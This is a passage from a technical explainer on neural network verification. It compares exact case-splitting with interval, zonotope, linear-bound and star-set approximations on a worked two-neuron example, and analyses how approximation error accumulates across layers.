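# Approximation error and computing cost in neural network verification

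## What is to be proved, and why exact computation is given up

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this, because even a single image has far more slightly altered versions than anyone could run. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, therefore has to reason about the whole region at once. Doing so exactly is possible in principle for the networks described here, but the computing time can grow much faster than the size of the network. Most verifiers therefore use approximations, which are less precise but take less computing time.

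### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies an activation function f. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes this as f(Ax + b), where the matrix A contains the weights and the vector b contains the biases. In a ReLU network, f is either the identity or the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron computes one entry of a layer's output. A ReLU neuron is active when the input to its ReLU is positive and inactive when it is negative. At exactly zero, it can be called either.

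Two small networks in Bollig's lecture notes show why a proof is useful. Both have two inputs and three ReLUs. The first has only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It also seems to approximate the maximum, but even millions of evaluations would not establish how large its error is on other inputs.

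The property to be proved is that, for every input in a given region, the network's output satisfies a given condition. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For image classifiers it is often a box around an image x, containing every x' that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel (an l-infinity ball). Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express this ball as linear constraints, which standard optimisation software accepts directly. The condition is then that the correct label keeps the highest score throughout the box. Certified accuracy, a common summary figure, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust to a stated perturbation.

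These requirements are narrower than "the classifier is right". People can specify that small changes to the input should not alter the answer, or that a controller should never issue a certain command in a certain situation. But Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that the network would hardly be needed if someone could.

Many such conditions require a number to stay on one side of a threshold. For example, "label A beats label B" means that the score of B minus the score of A stays below zero. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines the exact problem as deciding, for a network g, a box X and a threshold τ, whether g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X. This holds exactly when the true maximum of g on X is at most τ. The margin is the distance between that maximum and τ.

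### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5. On this region, the input to each ReLU can be anywhere from −2 to 2, so either neuron can be active or inactive. A neuron is unstable if the current bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative on the region. This network has two unstable neurons, so there are four cases, one for each combination of active and inactive.

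| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y equals | Largest y | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | x1 = 1, any x2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | the whole case |

The two diagonals cut the square of inputs into four triangles, and y is a linear function on each triangle. A linear function on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner. The corners of these triangles are the centre of the square, where y is 0, and the square's four corners, where y is 2, 2, 0 and 0. The exact maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

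The number of cases depends on the input region as well as the network. If x1 ranged only from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25, both sums would always be positive, so both neurons would be stable and only one case (y = 2·x1) would need checking.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification task as a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gives one of three answers. "Proved" means that no input in the region violates the condition. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input that violates the condition, which anyone can check by running the network once. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time.

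A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Users cannot do without soundness, and the competition's scoring reflects this: a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its tasks, though the user can get more answers by allowing more time.

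Incomplete verifiers use over-approximations, which are sets or bounds that contain every value the network can take and possibly some it cannot. The small network's output ranges from 0 to 2, so "y lies between 0 and 2.4" is an over-approximation. It proves the property because 2.4 is below 2.5. "y lies between 0 and 3" is also an over-approximation, but it is too loose to prove the property. The approximation error is the distance between the computed bound and the true extreme value. It is 0.4 for the first bound and 1 for the second, and only the first error is smaller than the margin of 0.5.

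A bound of 3 does not refute the property either. The approximation contains a point where y exceeds 2.5, but no input to the real network produces that point, so it is a spurious counterexample. The verifier has to answer "unknown" or try a refinement, which replaces the approximation with a more precise one. If the threshold were 1.5, the input (1, 0), where y is 2, would refute the property, and no sound bound could prove it.

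### Two cases for every unstable neuron

The hand calculation extends to any ReLU network. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) splits the relation z = ReLU(s) into two cases, s ≤ 0 with z = 0 and s ≥ 0 with z = s. Choosing one case for every neuron gives an activation pattern. Within a pattern, the network is an affine function (linear plus a constant) and the inputs that follow the pattern form a polyhedron. Finding the largest output there is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

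The trouble is that n unstable neurons can have up to 2^n patterns: four for two neurons, about a million for twenty, and a 91-digit number for three hundred. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that every mechanism that removes unstable neurons shrinks the worst-case search by a multiplicative factor. For ReLUs, each unstable neuron removed halves the search.

Mixed-integer programming hands the cases to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, where 1 stands for active. For a neuron of the small network, with input s between −2 and 2 and output z, the constraints are

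z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ 2a, z ≤ s + 2(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces z = s, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. The solver searches over the 0/1 choices by branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. To get those bounds, it lets a take any value between 0 and 1. This is a relaxation, which replaces an exact constraint with a looser one that is easier to compute with. So even the exact method uses approximations internally, and when they are good it avoids many of the 2^n cases.

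How many cases the solver avoids depends heavily on the region. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, far more than 2^n would suggest is feasible, because most of those neurons were stable on the small boxes they checked. In one test on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to be robust, they computed the neurons' bounds over all valid images instead of over the small box around each one. This could not change the final answer, but it raised the average solving time from 0.08 to 56 seconds and the average number of cases explored from about 2 to 650. The number of neurons left unstable by the current bounds is a better guide to solving time than network size alone.

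### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The best-known early demonstration of exact verification used networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was then still in development. The system relied on a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. As a possible replacement, researchers had built a prototype of 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs (such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft), five outputs (one score per manoeuvre), six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

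*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to these networks. The program treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after the program had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds determined which case applied to each of the others without splitting them.

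Reluplex was still slow. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, in about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. On a different property it found a real counterexample, an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. A commercial mixed-integer solver answered three of eight simpler queries within about a second each but could not answer the other five in four hours; it timed out whenever a query required splitting.

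The proof time again depended heavily on the size of the region. Katz and colleagues proved that, around one test point, no change of up to 0.01 in any input alters the advice. That proof took 6 seconds, while the proof for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

### How hard the exact problem is

Katz and colleagues gave the standard reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could avoid the case explosion altogether. Searching for a counterexample means deciding whether some input in the region produces a specified kind of output, and this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given the right hint, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them, but nobody has found one.

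The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses at once, each clause being an "or" of three variables or their negations. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. Add up the results for all n clauses. The total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always decide quickly whether the network's output reaches n could solve 3-SAT quickly.

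One gap remains because the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this piece lets every value through, and replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. The original proof used a violating input as the hint but didn't show that such an input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the hint and find the input with a linear program. The theorem still holds, and their argument shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number is capped at a constant.

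Simplifying the network in other ways does not help much. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide. Soltanalian describes a hard family that resembles the small network above. Each network in the family is built from a graph, with an input between 0 and 1 for each node and a pair ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) added to the output for each edge. The largest output is the greatest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two groups, and finding that number is a classic hard problem. Soltanalian also shows that hard cases do not depend on perfectly aligned weights. Under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to all the weights. This result is about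 the worst starting networks and does not establish how hard typical trained ones are.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) made a stronger claim, that enumerating all the linear pieces of a network is essentially the best possible method. The proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the claim has lost its support, but NP-completeness never depended on the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), cautions that results which assumed the hypothesis may still be true, and that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general. The algorithm also has no practical use. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it amounts to exhaustive search on every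 input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

Exact methods remain useful when networks are small or regions are narrow. *Hyperlyve* (2026) enumerates every linear piece of a network to certify the stability of control systems. It reports that this is practical, although even counting the pieces is NP-hard.

### What an approximation buys

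For larger problems, verifiers can give up exactness to reduce computation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a complete verifier relies on a search that is exponential in the worst case, while an incomplete one uses a relaxation that takes polynomial time but does not guarantee an answer. A looser bound takes less computation, and it is enough for a proof if its approximation error is smaller than the margin. For the small network, any upper bound below 2.5 is sufficient, even if the method never finds the true maximum of 2.

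The margin is not known beforehand because it depends on the true maximum, which the verifier does not compute. Whoever picks an approximation therefore has to guess how much error it can have and still prove the property.

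## Choosing an approximation for each layer

Most incomplete verifiers use bound propagation, which starts from the input region and computes bounds for each layer from the bounds of the layers before it. The methods differ mainly in how much they store about a layer's values. Intervals need two numbers per neuron. Zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets need far more, but they let the verifier track how neurons depend on one another.

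### Intervals

Take an affine layer s = Wx + b in which every entry of x lies between a known lower and upper limit, x_low and x_high. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, split W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. The bounds are then

s_low = W⁺·x_low + W⁻·x_high + b

s_high = W⁺·x_high + W⁻·x_low + b.

The verifier treats positive and negative weights separately because a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest term. The ReLU function never decreases, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the interval. A layer of n neurons takes on the order of n² multiplications, so bounding the whole network takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run it once.

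In the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2]. Each ReLU output therefore lies in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. The approximation error is 2, far more than the margin of 0.5.

For y to reach 4, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to equal 2, which requires x2 to be both 1 and −1. Interval propagation cannot rule this out, because after the first layer it stores only two ranges and not the fact that both depend on the same inputs. The simplest case of this dependency loss is x − x. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0.

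Dependency loss can also start in the description of the input region. Le and colleagues verified a network that decodes images sent by radio. If the receiver misjudges the phase of the signal, all the received symbols rotate by the same unknown angle. Giving each symbol its own interval would include cases where the symbols rotate by different angles, so they put a linear layer in front of the decoder, with two inputs that describe the shared rotation. On their large decoder, the median bound on the reconstruction error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, the number of cases they could prove safe rose from 19 to 192.

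### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps these dependencies by writing every quantity in terms of shared noise symbols, which are unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1:

c0 + c1·e1 + c2·e2 + … + cp·ep.

If x is written as e1, then x − x is e1 − e1, which is exactly 0. Affine layers add no approximation error, because a weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same kind.

An unstable ReLU does not fit this form. AI2, an early zonotope verifier, handled it with a general-purpose operation that merges two zonotopes into one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, found this operation slow and imprecise, and replaced it in their verifier DeepZ. On a plot of the ReLU's output z against its input s, they enclose the function between two parallel lines. If s ranges over [l, u], the enclosing parallelogram with the smallest area is

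z = λ·s + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)),

where e_new is a fresh noise symbol for the error at this neuron.

For the small network, set x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5:

z1 = 0.5·(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3

z2 = 0.5·(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

y = z1 + z2 = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4.

The symbol e2 has cancelled, and y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the interval method's 4, but the lower bound is looser than its 0 because the bottom edge of the parallelogram, 0.5·s, goes below zero, so neither method is always tighter. A verifier that runs both can intersect [0, 4] and [−1, 3] to get [0, 3].

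Minimizing the area at each neuron does not guarantee the narrowest range at the output. Parallel lines of slope 0 are also sound, and they give each neuron the range from 0 to u regardless of s. This reproduces the interval result, including its better lower bound.

The amount of computation depends on how many neurons are unstable, because each one adds a noise symbol and an affine layer with p symbols takes about n²·p multiplications. Singh and colleagues accordingly found that DeepZ slowed down as the perturbation ε grew. On their largest network, which was robustly trained and had 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties at ε = 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds.

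### Linear bounds substituted back to the input

The parallelogram forces the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. Linear-bound methods let them differ. For an unstable ReLU with input s in [l, u], they use

α·s ≤ z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), with any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. Because the ReLU is convex, its graph never rises above this line between them. The lower line is sound for every α in the range because α·s is at most s when s is positive and at most 0 when s is negative.

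The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at s = 0, where the gap is −u·l/(u − l). A wider interval can have a smaller maximum gap. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron on [−2, 18] with one on [−4, 4]. Their upper lines are 0.9·s + 1.8 and 0.5·s + 2, so the largest gap is 1.8 for the wide neuron and 2 for the narrow one.

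CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*) are well-known verifiers that combine these lines by back-substitution. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier first writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs. It replaces each ReLU output with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes the ReLU inputs as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, collects terms and repeats until only network inputs remain. The resulting linear function is easy to maximise over a box by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

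For the small network, the upper line of each neuron is 0.5·s + 1. Substituting gives

y ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x2 cancels before the verifier substitutes any numbers. With α = 0, the lower bound is 0, so y lies in [0, 3]. The same pair of neurons appears in the DeepPoly paper's worked example, with the same result. The error of 1 arises at the input (1, 0), where both ReLUs receive 1 and should return 1, but the upper line allows 1.5 for each.

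DeepPoly could keep both z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s as lower constraints, which would describe the ReLU more closely. Singh and colleagues keep only one because the number of constraints could otherwise explode during back-substitution. They choose the one that leaves the smaller area: z ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l, and z ≥ s otherwise. CROWN uses the same rule except in a tie, when u = −l, where it takes slope 1. In the small network, u = −l, and slope 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2, which is a worse lower bound than the 0 from plain intervals. Le and colleagues rank intervals as the fastest and loosest of these methods, which is generally true but does not hold for every bound.

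Letting the two slopes differ lets a verifier certify considerably larger perturbations, but it takes more computing time. CROWN's predecessor, Fast-Lin, used parallel lines, as DeepZ does, and Fast-Lin and DeepZ were equally precise in the DeepZ experiments. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest perturbation that CROWN and Fast-Lin could each certify. CROWN's was 21% larger on a handwritten-digit network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Computing time roughly doubled, from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds per image on the digits and from 9 to 17 seconds on the photographs.

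Each neuron's relaxation depends on its bounds l and u, so the verifier has to run back-substitution from each layer through all the layers before it. For m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total. Zhang and colleagues report a running time of about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

A faster variant computes l and u for the hidden neurons by interval propagation and substitutes back only from the output. For a single output condition, this reduces the computation to order m·n², but looser values of l and u make every relaxation looser. The small network's bounds are no looser, because intervals are exact for its first weighted sums.

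### Tuning the lower slope

The area rule picks each slope without regard to the property. A variant of the small network shows what this can cost. Replace the plus sign by a minus,

w = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

and try to prove that w stays below 2.5. The true maximum is 2, at (1, 1). Because the second ReLU has a negative weight, its lower line enters the upper bound:

w ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 − α·(x1 − x2) = (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1.

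The largest value on the box is 3 with α = 1, and the proof fails, but it is exactly 2 with any α up to 0.5, and the proof succeeds. Slopes 0 and 1 leave the same area at this neuron, so area is no basis for choosing between them.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turned this choice into an optimisation, now usually called alpha-CROWN. The verifier starts from some set of slopes, runs back-substitution and computes the derivative of the final bound with respect to each α. It moves every slope a small step in the direction that improves the bound, resets any value outside [0, 1] to the nearest end of that range, and repeats. This is gradient ascent for a lower bound and gradient descent for an upper bound. In the example above, starting from α = 1, the upper bound falls by 2 per unit decrease in α until α reaches 0.5. The verifier can stop after any number of steps, because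 every intermediate choice of slopes gives a sound bound.

Tuning α does not tighten the upper bound on the original y. Both ReLUs have positive weights, so the bound uses only their upper lines and stays at 3 for every α.

The main alternative to alpha-CROWN for tighter bounds was linear programming, which keeps both lower constraints on each ReLU. Xu and colleagues explain that if l and u stay fixed for all hidden neurons, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, so tuning them can tighten the later relaxations, while the linear program treats l and u as constants. Alpha-CROWN can therefore produce a tighter bound, and on a graphics processor its bounding step can be ten to a hundred times faster. Relaxing several neurons jointly, or using semidefinite constraints, can tighten the bounds further but takes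 more computation.

### Star sets

A star set describes the possible values of a layer as all points

c + a1·v1 + … + ap·vp

whose coefficients a1 to ap satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which the only inequalities are −1 ≤ ai ≤ 1. Affine layers are exact again: the verifier applies the weights to c and to each v, and leaves the inequalities alone.

Star sets can treat an unstable ReLU exactly or approximately. The exact treatment splits the star in two, adding s ≥ 0 to the inequalities for the active case and s ≤ 0 to those for the inactive case. On the small network this gives the same result as the hand calculation, and it has the same exponential worst case. The approximate treatment keeps a single star and adds a new coefficient for z, constrained by z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). These inequalities form a triangle, the tightest convex region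 around a single ReLU. The verifier then has to solve linear programs to find a neuron's range, and each program grows as the star gains inequalities.

| Approximation | Bounds on y | Error of the upper bound | Work for the k-th layer of n neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | 2 | about n² |
| Minimal-area zonotope | [−1, 3] | 1 | about n²·p, with p noise symbols |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [0, 3] | 1 | about k·n³ |
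| Single star set | [0, 3] | 1 | about n²·p, plus two linear programs per neuron |
| Exact | [0, 2] | 0 | up to twice as many cases per unstable neuron |

None of the four approximations proves that y stays below 2.5. On the input range [−2, 2], the interval's rectangle has area 8, the zonotope's parallelogram and the region between the two lines have area 4, and the triangle has area 2. The triangle still gives the same upper bound on y as the parallelogram, because they share an upper edge and the bound depends only on that edge.

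### Sigmoid, GELU and other activation functions

Other activation functions need their own pairs of lines. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape that curves upward for negative x and downward for positive x, so Zhang and colleagues choose its lines according to where [l, u] lies. If the sigmoid curves downward over the whole interval, any tangent is a valid upper line, and the chord between the endpoints is a valid lower line. If it curves upward over the whole interval, the chord is a valid upper line, and any tangent is a valid lower line. If the interval includes both parts, the upper line passes through the left endpoint and is tangent to the curve at a positive x, and the lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent at a negative x. A binary search finds the tangent points.

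Rules like these take work to derive for each new function, and many do not leave a slope free to tune. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, fix the slope m first and then shift the line up just far enough to clear the curve:

b = the maximum of f(x) − m·x for x in [l, u].

For a given slope m, the verifier can set b to the maximum of f(x) − m·x on the interval. Then f(x) ≤ m·x + b on the whole interval, so every slope gives a sound upper line. Using the minimum instead gives a sound lower line. The verifier can then tune m by gradient steps, as alpha-CROWN does with α. For a ReLU on [−2, 2] with m = 0.5, the maximum is 1, which gives the familiar upper line 0.5·x + 1.

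The maximum has to lie at an endpoint or at a point where the curve's own slope equals m. For the sigmoid, these points have a formula:

x = −log(1/t − 1), with t = ½ ± √(¼ − m).

On [−2, 2] with m = 0.2, the candidates are −2, −0.96, 0.96 and 2, where f(x) − m·x is about 0.519, 0.469, 0.531 and 0.481. The sigmoid therefore lies between 0.2·x + 0.469 and 0.2·x + 0.531, up to rounding.

Some functions have no such formula, including GELU, which the language models GPT and BERT use. For these functions, the method encloses the curve once between two piecewise linear functions, using a known limit on how steep the curve can be. Each later shift then requires checking only the ends of the segments. Kern and colleagues also limit m to the slopes of lines that can touch the curve's convex hull, since any steeper or flatter line is looser than one within that range.

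In tests on 100 handwritten-digit images per network, this method proved 75 images robust for GELU, compared with 70 for alpha-CROWN, but took 5,794 seconds instead of 3,488. For Mish, a function that multiplies x by the hyperbolic tangent of a logarithm, it proved 66 robust, compared with 6 for alpha-CROWN, in less than half the time. Alpha-CROWN breaks Mish into elementary operations and relaxes each one separately, which has the same effect as adding layers to the network. For the sigmoid, which already had good hand-made rules, both methods proved 33 images robust, and the new one was slower. The method therefore helps most with functions that have no good relaxation of their own.

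A user could avoid the problem by replacing an awkward activation function with ReLU, but the network may perform worse. Le and colleagues used PReLU in their radio decoder, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned factor instead of setting them to zero. Replacing PReLU with ReLU reduced image quality by about two decibels, so they extended the relaxation to PReLU.

### Products and softmax in attention

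Shifting a line works for functions of a single input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain operations that combine several inputs. An attention layer multiplies the entries of a query vector by the matching entries of each key vector and adds up the products, which gives one score per key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

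A product q·k is hard to bound because both factors depend on the network's input. If q lies in [qL, qU] and k in [kL, kU], two planes bound the product from above:

A = kU·q + qL·k − qL·kU

B = kL·q + qU·k − qU·kL.

Plane A follows from (q − qL)(kU − k) ≥ 0 and plane B from (qU − q)(k − kL) ≥ 0. Both inequalities hold because none of the factors can be negative. When both ranges are [−1, 1], A is q − k + 1 and B is k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, which plane B matches exactly, while plane A gives 3. Plane A is exact at the opposite corner, where q = −1 and k = 1.

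The smaller of the two planes is a better bound than either, but it is not linear, and carrying both through the network would multiply the number of bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by expressing the combination with a ReLU. One way to write it is

min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).

Replacing the ReLU by its lower line α·(A − B) gives the linear bound (1 − α)·A + α·B, a blend of the two planes. The verifier can tune α like any other slope. In the example, α = 0.5 gives the constant bound 1, which is at most 2 above the true product, while plane A alone can be 4 above it. Liu and colleagues tested their method on 1,400 tasks with ten language classifiers. It improved precision on most of them but took more time.

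Softmax is harder to relax well because each weight depends on all the scores. Verifiers usually relax the weights first and then combine them into the quantity they need to bound. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) minimise that combination directly in *Vertex-Softmax*. They prove that, given an interval for each of K scores and a coefficient for each weight, the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2^K possibilities, but sorting the coefficients reduces them to K + 1, because the scores with the smallest coefficients take their upper limits, the others take their lower limits, and only the cut-off is unknown. The calculation takes O(K log K) time.

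They tested this on small attention networks that tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. At ε = 0.03, the verifier could certify 77.8% of correctly classified images, up from 20.3% with CROWN. With all ten digits and ε = 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

No method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, but the intervals don't capture how the scores depend on each other. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, the smallest possible weight on the second is about 0.12, which occurs when the first score is 1 and the second is −1. If the two scores were always equal, the weight would always be 0.5. For full attention blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore also run ordinary CROWN, which keeps some of those dependencies, and use the tighter of the two bounds.

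### Matching the method to the problem

Intervals suit very large networks and tasks that require bounds repeatedly. They take little enough computation to use at every training step. On a network trained without verification in mind, they are likely to be too loose after a few layers, because the errors compound with depth.

Zonotopes work well when the input region is small enough that most neurons are stable, since only unstable neurons add noise symbols. But they start with one symbol per perturbed input, or 784 for a handwritten-digit image. Back-substitution avoids this initial overhead because the number of inputs affects the computation only at the first layer. Linear bounds are therefore the natural default for moderately sized image classifiers.

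Star sets make most sense for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. Having few inputs also makes exact splitting more realistic, because most activation patterns cannot occur. For example, a single layer of 300 ReLUs on two inputs defines 300 lines that cut the plane into at most 45,151 pieces, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable activation patterns. Further layers add more pieces.

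The remaining choice is how long to spend tuning slopes. In Kern and colleagues' experiments on a sigmoid network, alpha-CROWN proved 27 of 100 images robust in 16 seconds with its starting slopes. Tuning raised this to 33 but took 3,185 seconds. On a similar network with tanh activations, tuning doubled the number from 10 to 20 but increased the time from 19 to 3,579 seconds. It makes sense to run the untuned method on every input first and tune only where it fails.

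## How errors accumulate from layer to layer

The small network has a single layer of ReLUs, so its relaxations add error only once. In a deeper network, each layer receives values that already contain error, makes that error larger or smaller, and adds some of its own. Over many layers, a small error near the input can grow to exceed any realistic margin.

### A recursion for the error

Suppose a verifier replaces each exact layer T_l with an approximate layer T′_l. Call the exact values after layer l h_l, the approximate values h′_l, and the largest difference between them in any entry e_l. Let δ_l be the most by which T_l and T′_l can differ on the same input, and let α_l, the layer's amplification, be the most by which T′_l can multiply the distance between two inputs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising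 Solvers*, split the difference after layer l into two parts:

h_l − h′_l = [T_l(h_(l−1)) − T′_l(h_(l−1))] + [T′_l(h_(l−1)) − T′_l(h′_(l−1))].

The first bracket compares the two layers on the same input, so it is at most δ_l. The second compares the approximate layer on two inputs that are e_(l−1) apart, so it is at most α_l·e_(l−1). Therefore

e_l ≤ δ_l + α_l·e_(l−1).

Both networks start from the same input, so e_0 = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly over L layers gives

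e_L ≤ δ_L + α_L·δ_(L−1) + α_L·α_(L−1)·δ_(L−2) + … + (α_L·…·α_2)·δ_1.

If every layer has the same δ and α, the sum is δ·(α^L − 1)/(α − 1), or L·δ when α = 1. For ten layers that each add 0.01, the amplification makes an enormous difference:

| α | Limit on the error after ten layers | Part from the first layer | Part from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
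| 2 | 10.23 | 5.12 | 0.01 |

With α = 2, halving the error added by the first layer lowers the limit by 2.56, while halving the error added by the last layer lowers it by 0.005. Extra precision therefore lowers the limit most in the early layers if the network amplifies errors, and in the late layers if it shrinks them.

Zamir (2026) proves in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* that keeping every layer within a fixed tolerance does not by itself limit the error of the final output, so knowing δ without α is not enough to bound that error.

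If distance is measured as the largest difference in any entry, an affine layer's amplification is the largest row sum of its absolute weights. In the small network, the upper line 0.5·s + 1 is at most 1 above the ReLU, so δ_1 = 1. The output layer adds two neurons, so α_2 = 2, and it involves no approximation, so δ_2 = 0. The recursion then gives e_2 ≤ 2. The gap is 2 at the centre of the square, where y is 0 and its upper bound x1 + 2 is 2. But the approximation error is only 1, because the upper bound is largest at x1 = 1, where the gap is 1. The recursion bounds the gap at every input, so it can overstate the error in the maximum.

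The same formula gives the precision that a given margin requires. Li and colleagues enclose a smooth activation function between two staircases, and they prove that the verifier reaches an answer once the steps are narrow enough. For example, a network might have ten layers, an activation function with slope at most 1, a margin of 0.5, and neurons whose inputs range over intervals of width 4. If each layer's weights have amplification 1, the formula requires steps narrower than 0.0125, or just over 320 steps per neuron. If the amplification is 2, it requires about 33,000. Their encoding numbers the steps in binary, so each neuron needs 9 binary variables in the first case and 15 in the second. These are worst-case requirements, and coarser steps may be enough in practice.

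### The wrapping effect

Errors can grow even when there is no activation function to relax. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and the layer

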